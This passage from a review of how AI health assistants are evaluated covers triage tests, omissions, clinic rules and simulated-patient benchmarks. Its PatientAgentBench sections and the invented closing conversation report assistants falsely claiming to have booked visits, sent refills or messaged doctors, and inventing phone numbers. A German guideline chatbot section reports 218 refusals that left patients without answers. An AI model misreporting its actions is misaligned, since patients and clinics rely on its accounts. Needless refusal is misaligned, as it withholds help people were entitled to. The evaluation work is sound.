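Older chatbots had a simpler version of the same fault. When asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o gave advice for a swallowed penny. Draelos and colleagues' grader wanted it to check that the object was a penny, because a button battery looks similar and a doctor must remove it urgently.

### Missed emergencies and the format of the answer

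In the most widely reported grading study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched it. They used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether somebody had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of urgency for each case, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Across the 960 answers, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. It also advised seeing a doctor in 65% of answers about patients who could have stayed at home.

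The 52% is 33 out of 64 answers, and the 64 cover only two conditions. Of the 33, 28 were about a worsening asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of 128 answers on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health told every patient to go to the emergency department. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose how many cases of each kind to include.

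The asthma answers are still troubling. In one version, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four inhaler doses, and test results suggested that their breathing was failing. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. According to Mount Sinai's account of the work, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool often identified dangerous findings in its explanation but reassured the patient anyway.

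The test also found that ChatGPT Health sometimes failed to display the suicide crisis line banner it is supposed to show users at high risk, an omission that graders reading ordinary text might never have noticed. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs.

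OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection has some force, because the prompt told the model to rely only on the message, explain itself in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers reply that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than clinicians do, so the tool is unlikely to do better with them.

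Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested both arguments. They gave six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the basic version of each of the 60 descriptions, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region.

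| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies scored as under-triaged | All answers within the acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original, without the answer rules | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

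The emergency column is based on only four descriptions, again of asthma and ketoacidosis. The graders interpreted every free-text answer that counted as under-triage as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For suspected ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders, two language models instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, scored this as under-triage. A physician who reviewed two of the emergency answers considered both safe.

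An earlier version of the paper argued that the models do better in natural conversation, but the researchers withdrew that claim because free text did slightly worse overall in the new results. In the re-test, the models still scored badly in every format on asthma described by symptoms alone. Four of 12 answers recommended the emergency department under the original prompt, and none did in free text after rewriting. The reviewing physician doubted that this patient needed an emergency department. Part of the 52% therefore reflects disagreement among doctors about one asthma case, and part comes from requiring a single letter as the answer when the plan is conditional. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the researchers can't say how much the advice itself changed.

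Asking a model how sure it is doesn't help to find missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked for a confidence rating with each recommendation. The chatbots gave high ratings for all 23 emergencies they missed, but 95.6% of all their ratings were high.

### Why answers leave things out

The most direct cause is answering with too little information. The chatbots of 2024 almost always answered questions of fewer than ten words immediately. Replies from more recent models include questions more often. Of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 37% contained at least one question to the patient, and 60% made the advice to seek emergency care conditional on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. Conditional advice can replace a question if it includes the right condition and the patient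 can tell whether that condition applies.

A short question also gives the model little information about the patient. In the 2024 study, Gemini's advice on lowering blood pressure included eating more potassium-rich food, which is reasonable for most adults but can be fatal for someone with chronic kidney disease. Patients may not realise how general such an answer is. *Managing generative-AI health information resilience* describes "false personalization", in which a system appears to have tailored its advice because it repeats the user's details, but lacks information about examination findings, other medicines or local services that would change that advice.

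Models omit some points even when they have the knowledge and the record. Zhang and colleagues worded each cancer task in three ways. When they replaced a specific request with a broad one, asking the model to assess the patient and decide what to do next, the quality of decisions fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. Scores for the first round of tests fell in 88% of comparisons. In one case, a model given the broad request left out the biopsy, the scans for distant spread and the routine blood tests, all of which it had included when asked specifically about tests. Patients mostly ask broad questions, and they can't ask about points they don't know are missing.

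Length also matters. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models*, which covers many older systems, reports that a cap of about 650 words on ChatGPT's replies restricted what it could cover, and the triage test allowed only 150 words of explanation. But longer answers are not necessarily more complete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared each statement in the chatbots' answers with a reference answer. Copilot and Gemini often gave long answers, but much of the content matched nothing in the reference and was partly irrelevant to the patient's care. The physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study counted it as a fault when a critical point came at the very end of a long reply, where a patient was unlikely to reach it.

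A detailed checklist of what to cover improved average decision quality in 28 of Zhang and colleagues' 30 models, but average faithfulness to the record also fell in 28. In one answer, the checklist led the model to grade a side effect it had previously ignored, but also to state that the patient had an inflammation of the gullet, which nobody had confirmed. Developers who only ask for fuller answers may therefore get fewer omissions but more unsupported claims.

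### Why graders overlook omissions

A grader who checks an answer sentence by sentence can find every false statement and still miss every omission. To notice that the advice about apixaban lacks a stroke warning, the grader has to think of the warning independently. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own field, where a list of proposed tests looks fine to anyone who asks only whether each test is appropriate.

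Rubric writers do some of that thinking in advance, but a rubric covers only what they foresaw. Draelos and colleagues criticise OpenAI's HealthBench because it penalises unsafe advice only if a physician wrote that particular danger into the criteria for that question, and advice can be bad in endless ways. The same limit applies to omissions.

Scoring rules can make an omission look minor. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an omission earns nothing while an error loses half a point. Every criterion has equal weight, so leaving out a dental check lowers the score as much as leaving out the drug that the treatment depends on. Averages also hide failures. One version of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 95.1 out of 100 for safety when choosing treatment, but broke at least one safety criterion in 26.6% of cases.

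Experts also disagree about what an answer needs. Only one physician graded each answer in the 2024 study, so nobody can tell which of the "missing" facts a second physician would have missed too, or considered unnecessary. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' audit, a physician reconsidered 15 answers that had caused disagreement. The physician read the models' recommendations much as the automatic graders had, but chose a level of urgency within the benchmark's acceptable range in only six of the 15. (How well automatic graders detect errors is a separate matter.)

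### What a single graded answer cannot show

Graders who see only a question and an answer can't recognise policy nonalignment or tell whether a promised message was sent. A low error rate in these studies is therefore almost no evidence of how often two of the three errors occur.

The studies also stop after one reply. If a model asks a parent how old the baby is, researchers must either score the question as though it were the final advice or ban questions and score a guess. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask questions and get the same information. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

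An error rate measured on questions that researchers chose also cannot be scaled up to a population. Draelos and colleagues estimate that US patients receive more than two million unsafe answers a month. They multiplied Claude's 5% rate by 43 million questions, but 43 million is the number of people who ask at least once a month, many of whom presumably ask more than once. The calculation also assumes that their questions are as risky as the 222 in the test. Zhang and colleagues state that their rates are not estimates of clinical error or harm, because their mix of cases does not follow routine practice.

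Comparisons with doctors are also mostly missing. Draelos and colleagues expect that physicians answering their own patients would give unsafe advice far less than 5% of the time, but they did not measure this. When researchers have graded clinicians and models on the same written cases, the clinicians have sometimes done worse. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, set in Kenya, clinicians averaged 2.86 for following guidelines, while the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. Omission of critical information was another area with one of the largest gaps. Clinicians writing out an answer to a paper case may leave out steps that they would take with the patient in the room, so this comparison has the same weakness as the tests of models.

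Finally, graders read answers to questions that researchers have already worded. Their grades therefore could not have predicted the result of the randomised study of the public, in which models did well alone but did not help the people using them.

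## Comparing model answers with clinics' own replies and rules

To recognise policy nonalignment, a grader has to know what the patient's own service would have said. Some researchers compare model answers with the replies that clinic staff sent, or would have sent, to the same messages, and others compare them with the service's written rules. Either standard can catch errors that a grader with only general medical knowledge would miss. For example, such a grader might accept a reply offering a video visit, while someone who works at the clinic would know that the patient is in another state, where the clinic can't treat people by video.

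### Why models miss local rules

A model learns mostly from public text, which often repeats standard advice but contains few of the rules that individual clinics set on refills, fasting before a test or which site treats which patients. When a question depends on such a rule, the model gives the standard advice instead. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* lists several areas where reasonable-looking answers can conflict with local practice, including a hospital's triage process, its restrictions on which drugs doctors may prescribe, and how it escalates cases.

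Ohio State University's medical centre had this problem when it piloted Epic's draft tool in 2023 and 2024. The model had details such as the patient's allergies and future appointments, but little information about how the clinic worked. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025), two doctors reviewed 201 drafts, and at least one of them found wrong information or assumptions about clinic workflow in 32 (16%). The tool then ran on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and the team had picked the messages for variety, so the figure is not a current error rate. But even a better model would lack information about the clinic's workflow unless someone supplied it. Lee suggests supplying it, but warns that the clinic would have to pay for the extra text the model processes and for staff to keep the instructions up to date.

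Supplying the rules is harder when they conflict. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that searches a library of authoritative documents, some of which disagree. The model receives the conflicting passages together, so a grader could fault it for following either one. The developers leave open whether it should prefer the local or the most recent protocol, show both with their sources, or point out the conflict.

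Other rules may not be in any document. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used past replies in place of written rules. For each draft written at Stanford Health Care, they gave an automatic grader up to five replies that clinicians had sent to similar messages. A physician judged the retrieved replies helpful for 86% of a sample of messages. Even so, a physician who reviewed 100 drafts found far more violations of clinic workflow than the automatic grader did, whether or not the grader had the past replies. One likely reason is that a past reply shows what a clinician decided in one case, but not the rule behind the decision.

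### What clinicians would have written

The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* uses clinicians' replies directly as the standard. The researchers collected about 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and the primary care clinicians of a rural US health system. They kept 144,000 of these for training models, so the test results come from only 700 messages. For 300 real messages, the standard was the reply a clinician had sent at the time. For another 300 real messages and 100 partly synthetic ones, paid clinicians wrote the reply they would send with unlimited time.

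The researchers worked with primary care doctors and nurses to sort the content of clinicians' replies into eight themes. The logistics theme includes scheduling, billing and confirming clinic policies, as in "We can only offer telehealth in the state". The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each theme, averaged over the three sets of messages. It includes three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, before and after the researchers trained them on the themes.

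| Theme | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Logistics | 56% | 59% | 36% |
| Care coordination | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| What to do if things change | 22% | 18% | 25% |

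Before training, the models offered far more medical opinion than the clinicians did and asked far fewer questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

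The study estimates how much editing a draft needs at two levels. At the content level, an automatic grader checks whether each sentence of the clinician's reply has matching content in the draft. The clinician would have to add the sentences with no match and delete whatever is left over in the draft. Suppose the clinician wrote five sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match. The draft covers 40% of the reply (its recall), but only 20% of the draft is usable (its precision). The score, called edit-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.27. At the theme level, the draft and the reply only have to contain the same kinds of content.

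The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the themes, scored 0.26 for content and 0.64 for themes. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24 for content. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways, so a low content score does not mean that the draft contains errors.

Neither the theme level nor the content level isolates policy nonalignment. If the clinician explains that video visits are available only within the state and the draft offers them anywhere, both texts contain logistics, so the theme level counts them as agreeing. The content level would register a difference, but it would register the same difference if the draft hadn't mentioned video visits. The similar shares of logistics in the table, 56% for clinicians and 59% for untrained models, are therefore not evidence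 that the models got the clinic's rules right.

Adaptation helped most with asking questions. In the most elaborate method, TADPOLE, the researchers trained each model on past replies, then trained it to prefer versions of a reply with a theme added over versions with the theme removed. On the partly synthetic messages, this raised the theme score for questions about symptoms from 0.17 to 0.79, and for questions about medicines from 0.08 to 0.49. But the score for logistics fell from 0.54 to 0.19, and it also fell on both sets of real messages. Giving the models five similar past exchanges, without any training, hardly changed the logistics score. A hospital that adopted the training to get better questions might therefore get drafts that more often leave out clinic policy when it is needed.

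A model trained on old replies can also learn outdated rules. The Dartmouth exchanges date from 2020 to 2024, and the stock phrases that clinicians pasted into their replies included an instruction to call a COVID-19 hotline. Such instructions remain in the archived replies after clinics stop using them.

None of the methods averaged more than 0.15 for content when scored against the replies that clinicians had sent at the time. The researchers suspect that clinicians drew on knowledge scattered through the record system, which the models could not see. They also note that clinicians write these replies under time pressure, so the replies are a questionable standard for completeness. Only 3% of the replies sent at the time contained any safety-netting, compared with 7% of the unhurried replies to real messages and 56% of the replies to partly synthetic ones. Some clinicians told the researchers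 that safety-netting plans burden patients more than they help. A draft that adds a necessary warning can therefore lose points because the clinician left it out.

Dartmouth's article reports that adapting models to individual physicians can reduce editing by 26%. This figure is the study's best content score, interpreted as the editing saved compared with having no draft. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25, or 25%, without adaptation, so the 26% does not measure the benefit of adaptation. The researchers estimated the editing from the text alone and have yet to study how long clinicians spend on it.

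### Grading with the patient's record open

Clinicians who can see a patient's record can judge whether a draft reply suits that patient without comparing it with a colleague's reply. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*. Six clinicians rated three drafts for each of 51 messages that patients had sent to a radiation oncology department, without knowing which system had produced which draft. One system was Epic's built-in tool. The other two were the institution's own, which searched the hospital record and a radiation oncology database, then used GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reply.

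On a five-point scale of overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, the GPT-4.1 system's 4.27 and the Gemini system's 4.39. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the institutional drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness. The systems differed in their models, prompts and access to data, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from searching the records.

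The better systems still gave unsuitable advice. All three drafts for one man with prostate cancer recommended repeating his PSA test, a blood test used to monitor the disease, every six months, which can be reasonable but was wrong for his situation. The Gemini system told another patient to fast before a PSA test, which is unnecessary. It may have repeated an instruction that applies to some other blood tests. Cao and colleagues did not count such errors systematically, so their study has no error rate to compare with the quality scores.

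The choice of messages also limits what the study can show about clinic rules. The team excluded simple administrative requests and questions that required access to live clinical or operational systems, which are the messages most likely to depend on local arrangements. The clinicians also did not rate their colleagues' replies, so nobody knows whether those would have scored above 4.39.

The nurse often commented that staff should discuss a draft with the treating physician before sending it, and the six clinicians disagreed about which kind of professional should respond to a given message. Who responds is a local arrangement, so a medically correct draft could still be sent by someone the department would not allow to give that advice.

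### When the supplied document causes the error

The obvious remedy for missing rules is to give the model the relevant documents and instruct it to follow them. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) did this for patients with rheumatic diseases in Germany, in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*. They built ten chatbots on GPT-4o, one for each disease or group of diseases, and each could retrieve passages only from the latest valid German guideline. The system retrieved up to eight passages for each question, and the model was instructed to keep strictly to them. Between September 2025 and January 2026, patients and other users asked the chatbots 6,291 questions.

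One answer stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease that mainly inflames the spine. This matched the guideline but was out of date, because regulators had since approved such drugs. A patient who believed the answer might not ask a rheumatologist about an available treatment. One user pointed out in a comment that two JAK inhibitors, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, were approved for the disease.

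An automatic grader judged that 45.0% of the answers fully followed the guideline, 44.2% partly followed it and 10.9% did not follow it. Wilhelmi and colleagues advise caution with these figures because the grader agreed only weakly with the one rheumatologist who checked a sample (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Even with a perfect grader, the adherence figures would not measure correctness, because adherence meant only that the retrieved passages supported the answer. The false statement about JAK inhibitors could therefore count as fully adherent, and a correct answer from the model's general knowledge could count as not adherent. The same grader rated correctness separately, and judged 79.1% of answers fully correct but only 45.0% fully adherent. The researchers found that some clinically appropriate answers drew on general knowledge, despite the instruction not to.

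Stricter limits would have prevented some of these departures, but limits also lead chatbots to refuse questions. The chatbots declined to answer 263 questions, and rheumatologists found that the guideline contained answers to only 45 of them. The other 218 refusals were faithful to the guideline but left patients without an answer. Adding sources would reduce such refusals but create more opportunities for the kind of conflict that the Zanzibar developers describe.

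Models can also make mistakes when the clinic's instructions are current and unambiguous. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested models against a fixed set of instructions for preparing for a bowel examination. The best models, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5.1, came close to 100% accuracy. Stronger models made far fewer mistakes about timing, but they still left instructions out, added extraneous ones or reasoned wrongly from them. o3 made few errors, but a large share of them were harmful. According to the study, such errors could mislead patients who had understood their instructions before asking a model.

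### A rule that medical knowledge does not supply

Some rules exist for reasons unrelated to the patient's treatment. In many countries, a pregnant woman who asks whether she is having a boy or a girl could be told when a scan can show the sex. Indian law forbids clinicians to reveal the sex of a fetus, because some families have used the information to abort girls. The assistant described in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) therefore had to avoid any speculation about the sex. There is no reason to expect a general model to follow this rule unless it can identify that the woman is in India and that the rule applies there.

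A grader from another country could easily give full marks to an answer that breaks the rule, because the information might be accurate, kindly worded and exactly what the woman asked for. More medical knowledge would not help the grader notice the problem, since the objection to the answer is legal and social.

Jha and colleagues also restricted the assistant to general information and advice about when to seek care, partly because regulations in its setting allow only human practitioners to diagnose a patient or prescribe a specific treatment. They compiled its library from documents on Indian maternal health, including guidelines for health workers and patients, and material from the World Health Organization.

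Nobody could write down all the requirements at the start. The technical and medical experts worked out what the assistant should and shouldn't do by discussing the answers of intermediate versions. This suggests that clinics may struggle to list all their rules for a model, because staff may not think to mention a rule until they see an answer that breaks it.

### Several rules in one request

Patients often ask for several things at once. For example, a woman about to spend two months in another state might ask her clinic's assistant for a refill of her thyroid tablets and a video visit while she is away. The clinic refills this medicine only if the patient has had a blood test in the past year, and it can't offer video visits outside the state. The assistant should check on the blood test before promising the refill, decline the video visit and suggest another way to be seen. A model given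 both rules can still apply one and miss the other.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Single-Policy*. They had people label 1,000 real exchanges from the chatbots of an organisation they call Company M:

| Policies that applied to the request | Exchanges | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

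The study does not name Company M, a commercial firm, or identify it as a health service. Three of the seven authors work at Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Many of the policies, such as a ban on personalised medical advice, also concern what a chatbot may say rather than what care a patient can get. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often a clinic's assistant would break its rules.

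The error rate rose from 9.4% for requests involving one policy to 29% for those involving several. If each policy independently carried the same 9.4% chance of error, a request involving two would go wrong about 18% of the time (1 − 0.906²), and reaching 29% would take between three and four policies per request. Many of these requests may have involved that many policies, combining policies may have caused additional errors, or requests involving several policies may be harder for other reasons.

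A controlled experiment supports the idea that the combination of policies itself causes errors. Liu and colleagues generated 30 fictional companies, each in a different industry, and tested five models on the same policies separately and together. The models got 2.4–4.2% of the single-policy questions wrong, but between 15.9% (GPT-5.5) and 49.3% of the combined ones. The number of rules did not explain the difference, because the error rate was only 1.3% on questions involving several rules that did not affect each other. Longer questions were hardly more error-prone than shorter ones.

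For seven of the nine models in the full test, the hardest combinations required the model to check a condition before answering, as with the blood test and the refill. The researchers designed the combined questions to provoke failures, so these rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. But a clinic that tests its assistant on one rule at a time could get excellent results and still know little about how it will handle the woman's message.

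### When the clinic's rule is worse for the patient

Clinics are sometimes wrong, but all of these comparisons assume they are right. The German guideline was out of date on JAK inhibitors, so a model that ignored it would have served a patient better. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Kenyan clinicians scored below the models on following guidelines. The best model also scored higher than they did on considering regional, cultural and resource-specific factors (4.86 versus 4.33 out of 5), where local clinicians might have been expected to do better. Although these were written cases, the results are a reason not to assume that a local clinician's reply is correct.

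Agreement with local guidance does not guarantee safety either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool for clinicians in Kenya. Evaluators found that 1,455 of 1,469 responses aligned with local guidelines, but judged that 115 responses contained potentially harmful recommendations. Only 14 responses were not rated as aligned, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones were.

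How well the objection holds depends on the kind of rule. Many rules describe what the service will do, and a model can't improve on them by disagreeing. If the clinic doesn't offer video visits in another state, telling a patient that it does will waste her time, even if such visits would be sensible. Similarly, a patient or clinic may want to change a law but can't rely on advice that assumes it has already changed.

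The objection is stronger for clinical instructions. Suppose a hospital tells patients to drink nothing from midnight before an operation, although anaesthetists' guidelines generally allow healthy adults to drink water until two hours beforehand. A model's advice that a patient may drink water at six in the morning has better evidence behind it than the hospital's rule. But the hospital may enforce its rule and postpone her operation if she drinks. Whether she should follow the advice therefore depends on how the hospital will respond as well as on the medical evidence.

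The same reasoning applies to the woman who takes apixaban, because her anaesthetist expects her to have followed the clinic's rule. If there is reason to doubt the clinic's instruction, a model can give her the instruction, explain the doubt and advise her to raise it with the clinic while there is still time to get an answer. If she can't reach the clinic, following its schedule is usually safer than combining parts of two schedules, unless the instruction puts her in immediate danger.

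A fair evaluation would record separately whether an answer matches the clinic's current rule and whether that rule is sound. If evaluators checked only for a match, a model would lose marks for correctly warning a patient about an outdated instruction. It could also earn full marks for advice that gets her operation cancelled if they judged only medical soundness and ignored the clinic's rule. Separate records would also show the clinic which rules to review, since a model that follows a bad rule will repeat it to every patient who asks.

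## Tests with simulated patients, records and booking tools

Researchers simulate a clinic to test whether an assistant's actions match what it tells patients. One language model plays the patient, the model under test replies, and a mock-up of the clinic's computer system logs every booking, refill and message. Graders can then check the log to see, for example, whether an assistant that promised to book a video visit did so. Comparing the model's answer with the clinic's rules can show that it was wrong to offer the visit, but not whether it booked one.

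### How a simulation works

Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, ran 12,000 of these conversations by putting ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. For each scenario, software picks attributes such as a condition, its severity, an age and a reason for getting in touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turns these into a medical record and a short account of what is troubling the patient. (Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, drew on real health records instead.)

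The model that plays the patient gets the record, the account and one of six personalities, such as anxious, terse or sceptical. It is told to start with whatever bothers the patient most and to give further details only when the assistant asks or when they come up naturally. The assistant sees the record but not the account, so it has to ask why the patient has got in touch and how serious the problem is.

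The assistant has 15 tools for looking up or changing information in the simulated clinic. It can find doctors and free appointments, book or cancel visits, request refills, message the patient's primary care doctor, put the patient in a queue for a video visit, and update details such as the pharmacy. The simulation saves each change, so a slot is no longer free once the assistant has booked it. A refill request fails if the patient has no refills left. The patient sees only the assistant's written replies. A conversation ends when the patient has no more questions or after 15 turns, and the average length is 6.5 turns.

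Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, act as a jury. They read the conversation, the log and the account that the assistant never saw, and apply 102 criteria under six headings: clinical safety, triage, workflow accuracy, task completion, helpfulness and conversational quality. Each heading gets a mark from 1 to 5, and an average of 3 or more is a pass. Clinicians also marked 75 of the conversations, and their marks were within one point of the jury's 79–93% of the time, depending on the heading.

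### Four kinds of infeasible action

Infeasible actions have different causes, and a simulation detects some of them much better than others. (PatientAgentBench also uses the word "infeasible", but for simulated patients whose details contradict each other, such as a pregnant patient whose recorded sex is male.)

Sometimes the patient lacks the means to follow the advice, such as money, transport, equipment or physical ability. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a University of Colorado study, includes an invented 27-year-old patient with asthma and no insurance, whose inhaler has been stolen and who can't afford another. Advice to take two puffs now would be sound for most people with asthma but useless to her. Models usually make this error because they lack information, but linking the model to her record could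 make the error more likely, because the record might still list the inhaler as an active prescription.

In other cases, the service doesn't exist or is closed. The weakest models in PatientAgentBench invented phone numbers and clinicians' names. A real number can also be useless if the clinic is closed, as it was for the woman with the missed apixaban tablet. Better models invent less, but even a model that never invents anything needs up-to-date opening hours to avoid sending patients to a closed clinic.

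An assistant may also offer to do something it can't. PatientAgentBench's messaging tool reaches only the patient's primary care doctor, so an assistant that offers to alert a dialysis centre can't do so. The scoring guide gives full credit for admitting this and suggesting a workaround, such as having the emergency department contact the centre. One likely cause of these offers is that models learn from text written by people who can make phone calls. Another is a mismatch between an assistant's instructions and its tools, for example when a hospital removes a booking function but leaves its description in the instructions.

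Finally, the assistant may say that it has done something it hasn't. Qwen3-Next-80B, the lowest-scoring model in PatientAgentBench, frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had used no tool at all. GPT-OSS-120B, which also scored poorly overall, rarely did this and offered workarounds instead. Every model had the same tools and instructions, so these can't fully explain the difference. Vatanparvar and colleagues suspect that it comes from how developers trained the models.

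A tool's design can also contribute to false reports. When the time a patient requested was unavailable, the booking tool could reserve the closest free slot, and some assistants then confirmed the booking without checking it against the patient's request. If the tool had returned an error instead, the assistant would have had to go back to the patient.

False reports are the hardest of these errors for patients to catch. A patient who reads that a refill is on its way has no reason to doubt it until the pharmacist finds no request, whereas a patient without a car knows that she can't follow advice to drive to the hospital.

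### What PatientAgentBench found

The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model passed under three of the six headings.

| Model | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 89% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 95% | 36% |
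| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 58% | 32% |

The models differed most on triage, with pass rates from 32% to 88%. All of them reliably recognised obvious emergencies, but they did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something administrative. For example, a patient with worsening symptoms and a record of suicidal thoughts might ask only to change pharmacies, and the models often made such changes without asking how the patient was.

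An assistant can fail on triage without giving dangerous advice. The criteria require it to ask at least one relevant clinical question before recommending or arranging care, except in clear emergencies and simple requests, and clinics might reasonably disagree about which requests are simple. The jury was also stricter than the clinicians, by about half a point on triage. The pass rates don't show how often the models would fail with a clinic's usual mix of patients, because the researchers deliberately made two thirds of the scenarios complicated.

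The four strongest models made safety errors in only 1–3% of conversations, or roughly 12 to 36 out of 1,200, and workflow errors in the same range. In almost all of their most serious safety failures, the model did not mention a crisis line to a suicidal patient. In the workflow failures, the models sometimes acted before the patient had confirmed the details, or passed on a tool's output without checking it. Some Claude models repeatedly told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3.

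These percentages probably understate how often patients got wrong information. According to the study, mistaken dates kept many otherwise good conversations from earning the top mark, which implies that those conversations still passed. A date that is wrong by one day can make a patient waste a trip or miss the appointment, so a pass from the jury does not guarantee that a patient could act on what the assistant wrote.

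The overall score is even less informative about safety. It is a weighted average in which safety has a weight of 2 and the other five headings have a combined weight of 6.3. A conversation with the lowest mark for safety and the highest for everything else would score (2 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) ÷ 8.3, or about 4.04, which is higher than the average for six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the overall score is not a safety gate and recommend looking at each heading separately.

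Better instructions helped more than a better model did. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to ask patients with complicated records about their health before acting, even on administrative requests. Opus's average triage mark rose from 3.70 to 4.36 and Sonnet's from 3.77 to 4.30, and safety marks rose by about 0.3. Task completion fell slightly, partly because the assistants put emergencies ahead of what the patient had asked for. The researchers designed the instructions to address weaknesses found with the benchmark and measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

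All the researchers work for Amazon, which has its own Health AI assistant. The assistant books appointments and manages medications for members of Amazon's One Medical clinics, and the company later extended it to its main website, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*. The benchmark tested other companies' models and not this assistant, so it doesn't show how the assistant would score. The finding that a good model still needs careful design around it also favors Amazon's business, since the company sells such designs. But anyone can check the finding, because Amazon has released the code and the scoring criteria.

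### One failed conversation, step by step

Vatanparvar and colleagues describe many failures but don't print a complete failed conversation. The one below is invented. It combines a patient from their published examples, the rules of their tools and errors they report in weaker models.

The patient is a 27-year-old man with diabetes and moderate kidney disease. He has taken ibuprofen for back pain every day for three weeks. He is now passing less urine, his ankles are swollen and he feels tired. His record lists ibuprofen and the blood pressure drug lisinopril as active prescriptions. Taken together, these drugs can further damage his kidneys.

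He first complains about his back, then asks for more ibuprofen and a phone call today. He doesn't mention his ankles because he doesn't know they have anything to do with the tablets.

The assistant immediately uses the refill tool. The tool checks that ibuprofen is on his record, that the prescription is active, that he has a refill left and that he has chosen a pharmacy. All four checks pass, so the tool reports success. None of them tests whether the drug is safe for him. The assistant was supposed to consider that, and one question about how he had been feeling might have revealed the problem.

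The assistant then replies that his refill is on its way and that it has messaged his kidney specialist, who will call this afternoon. The log contains a refill request but no message. The messaging tool could not have reached the specialist anyway, because it only sends messages to his primary care doctor.

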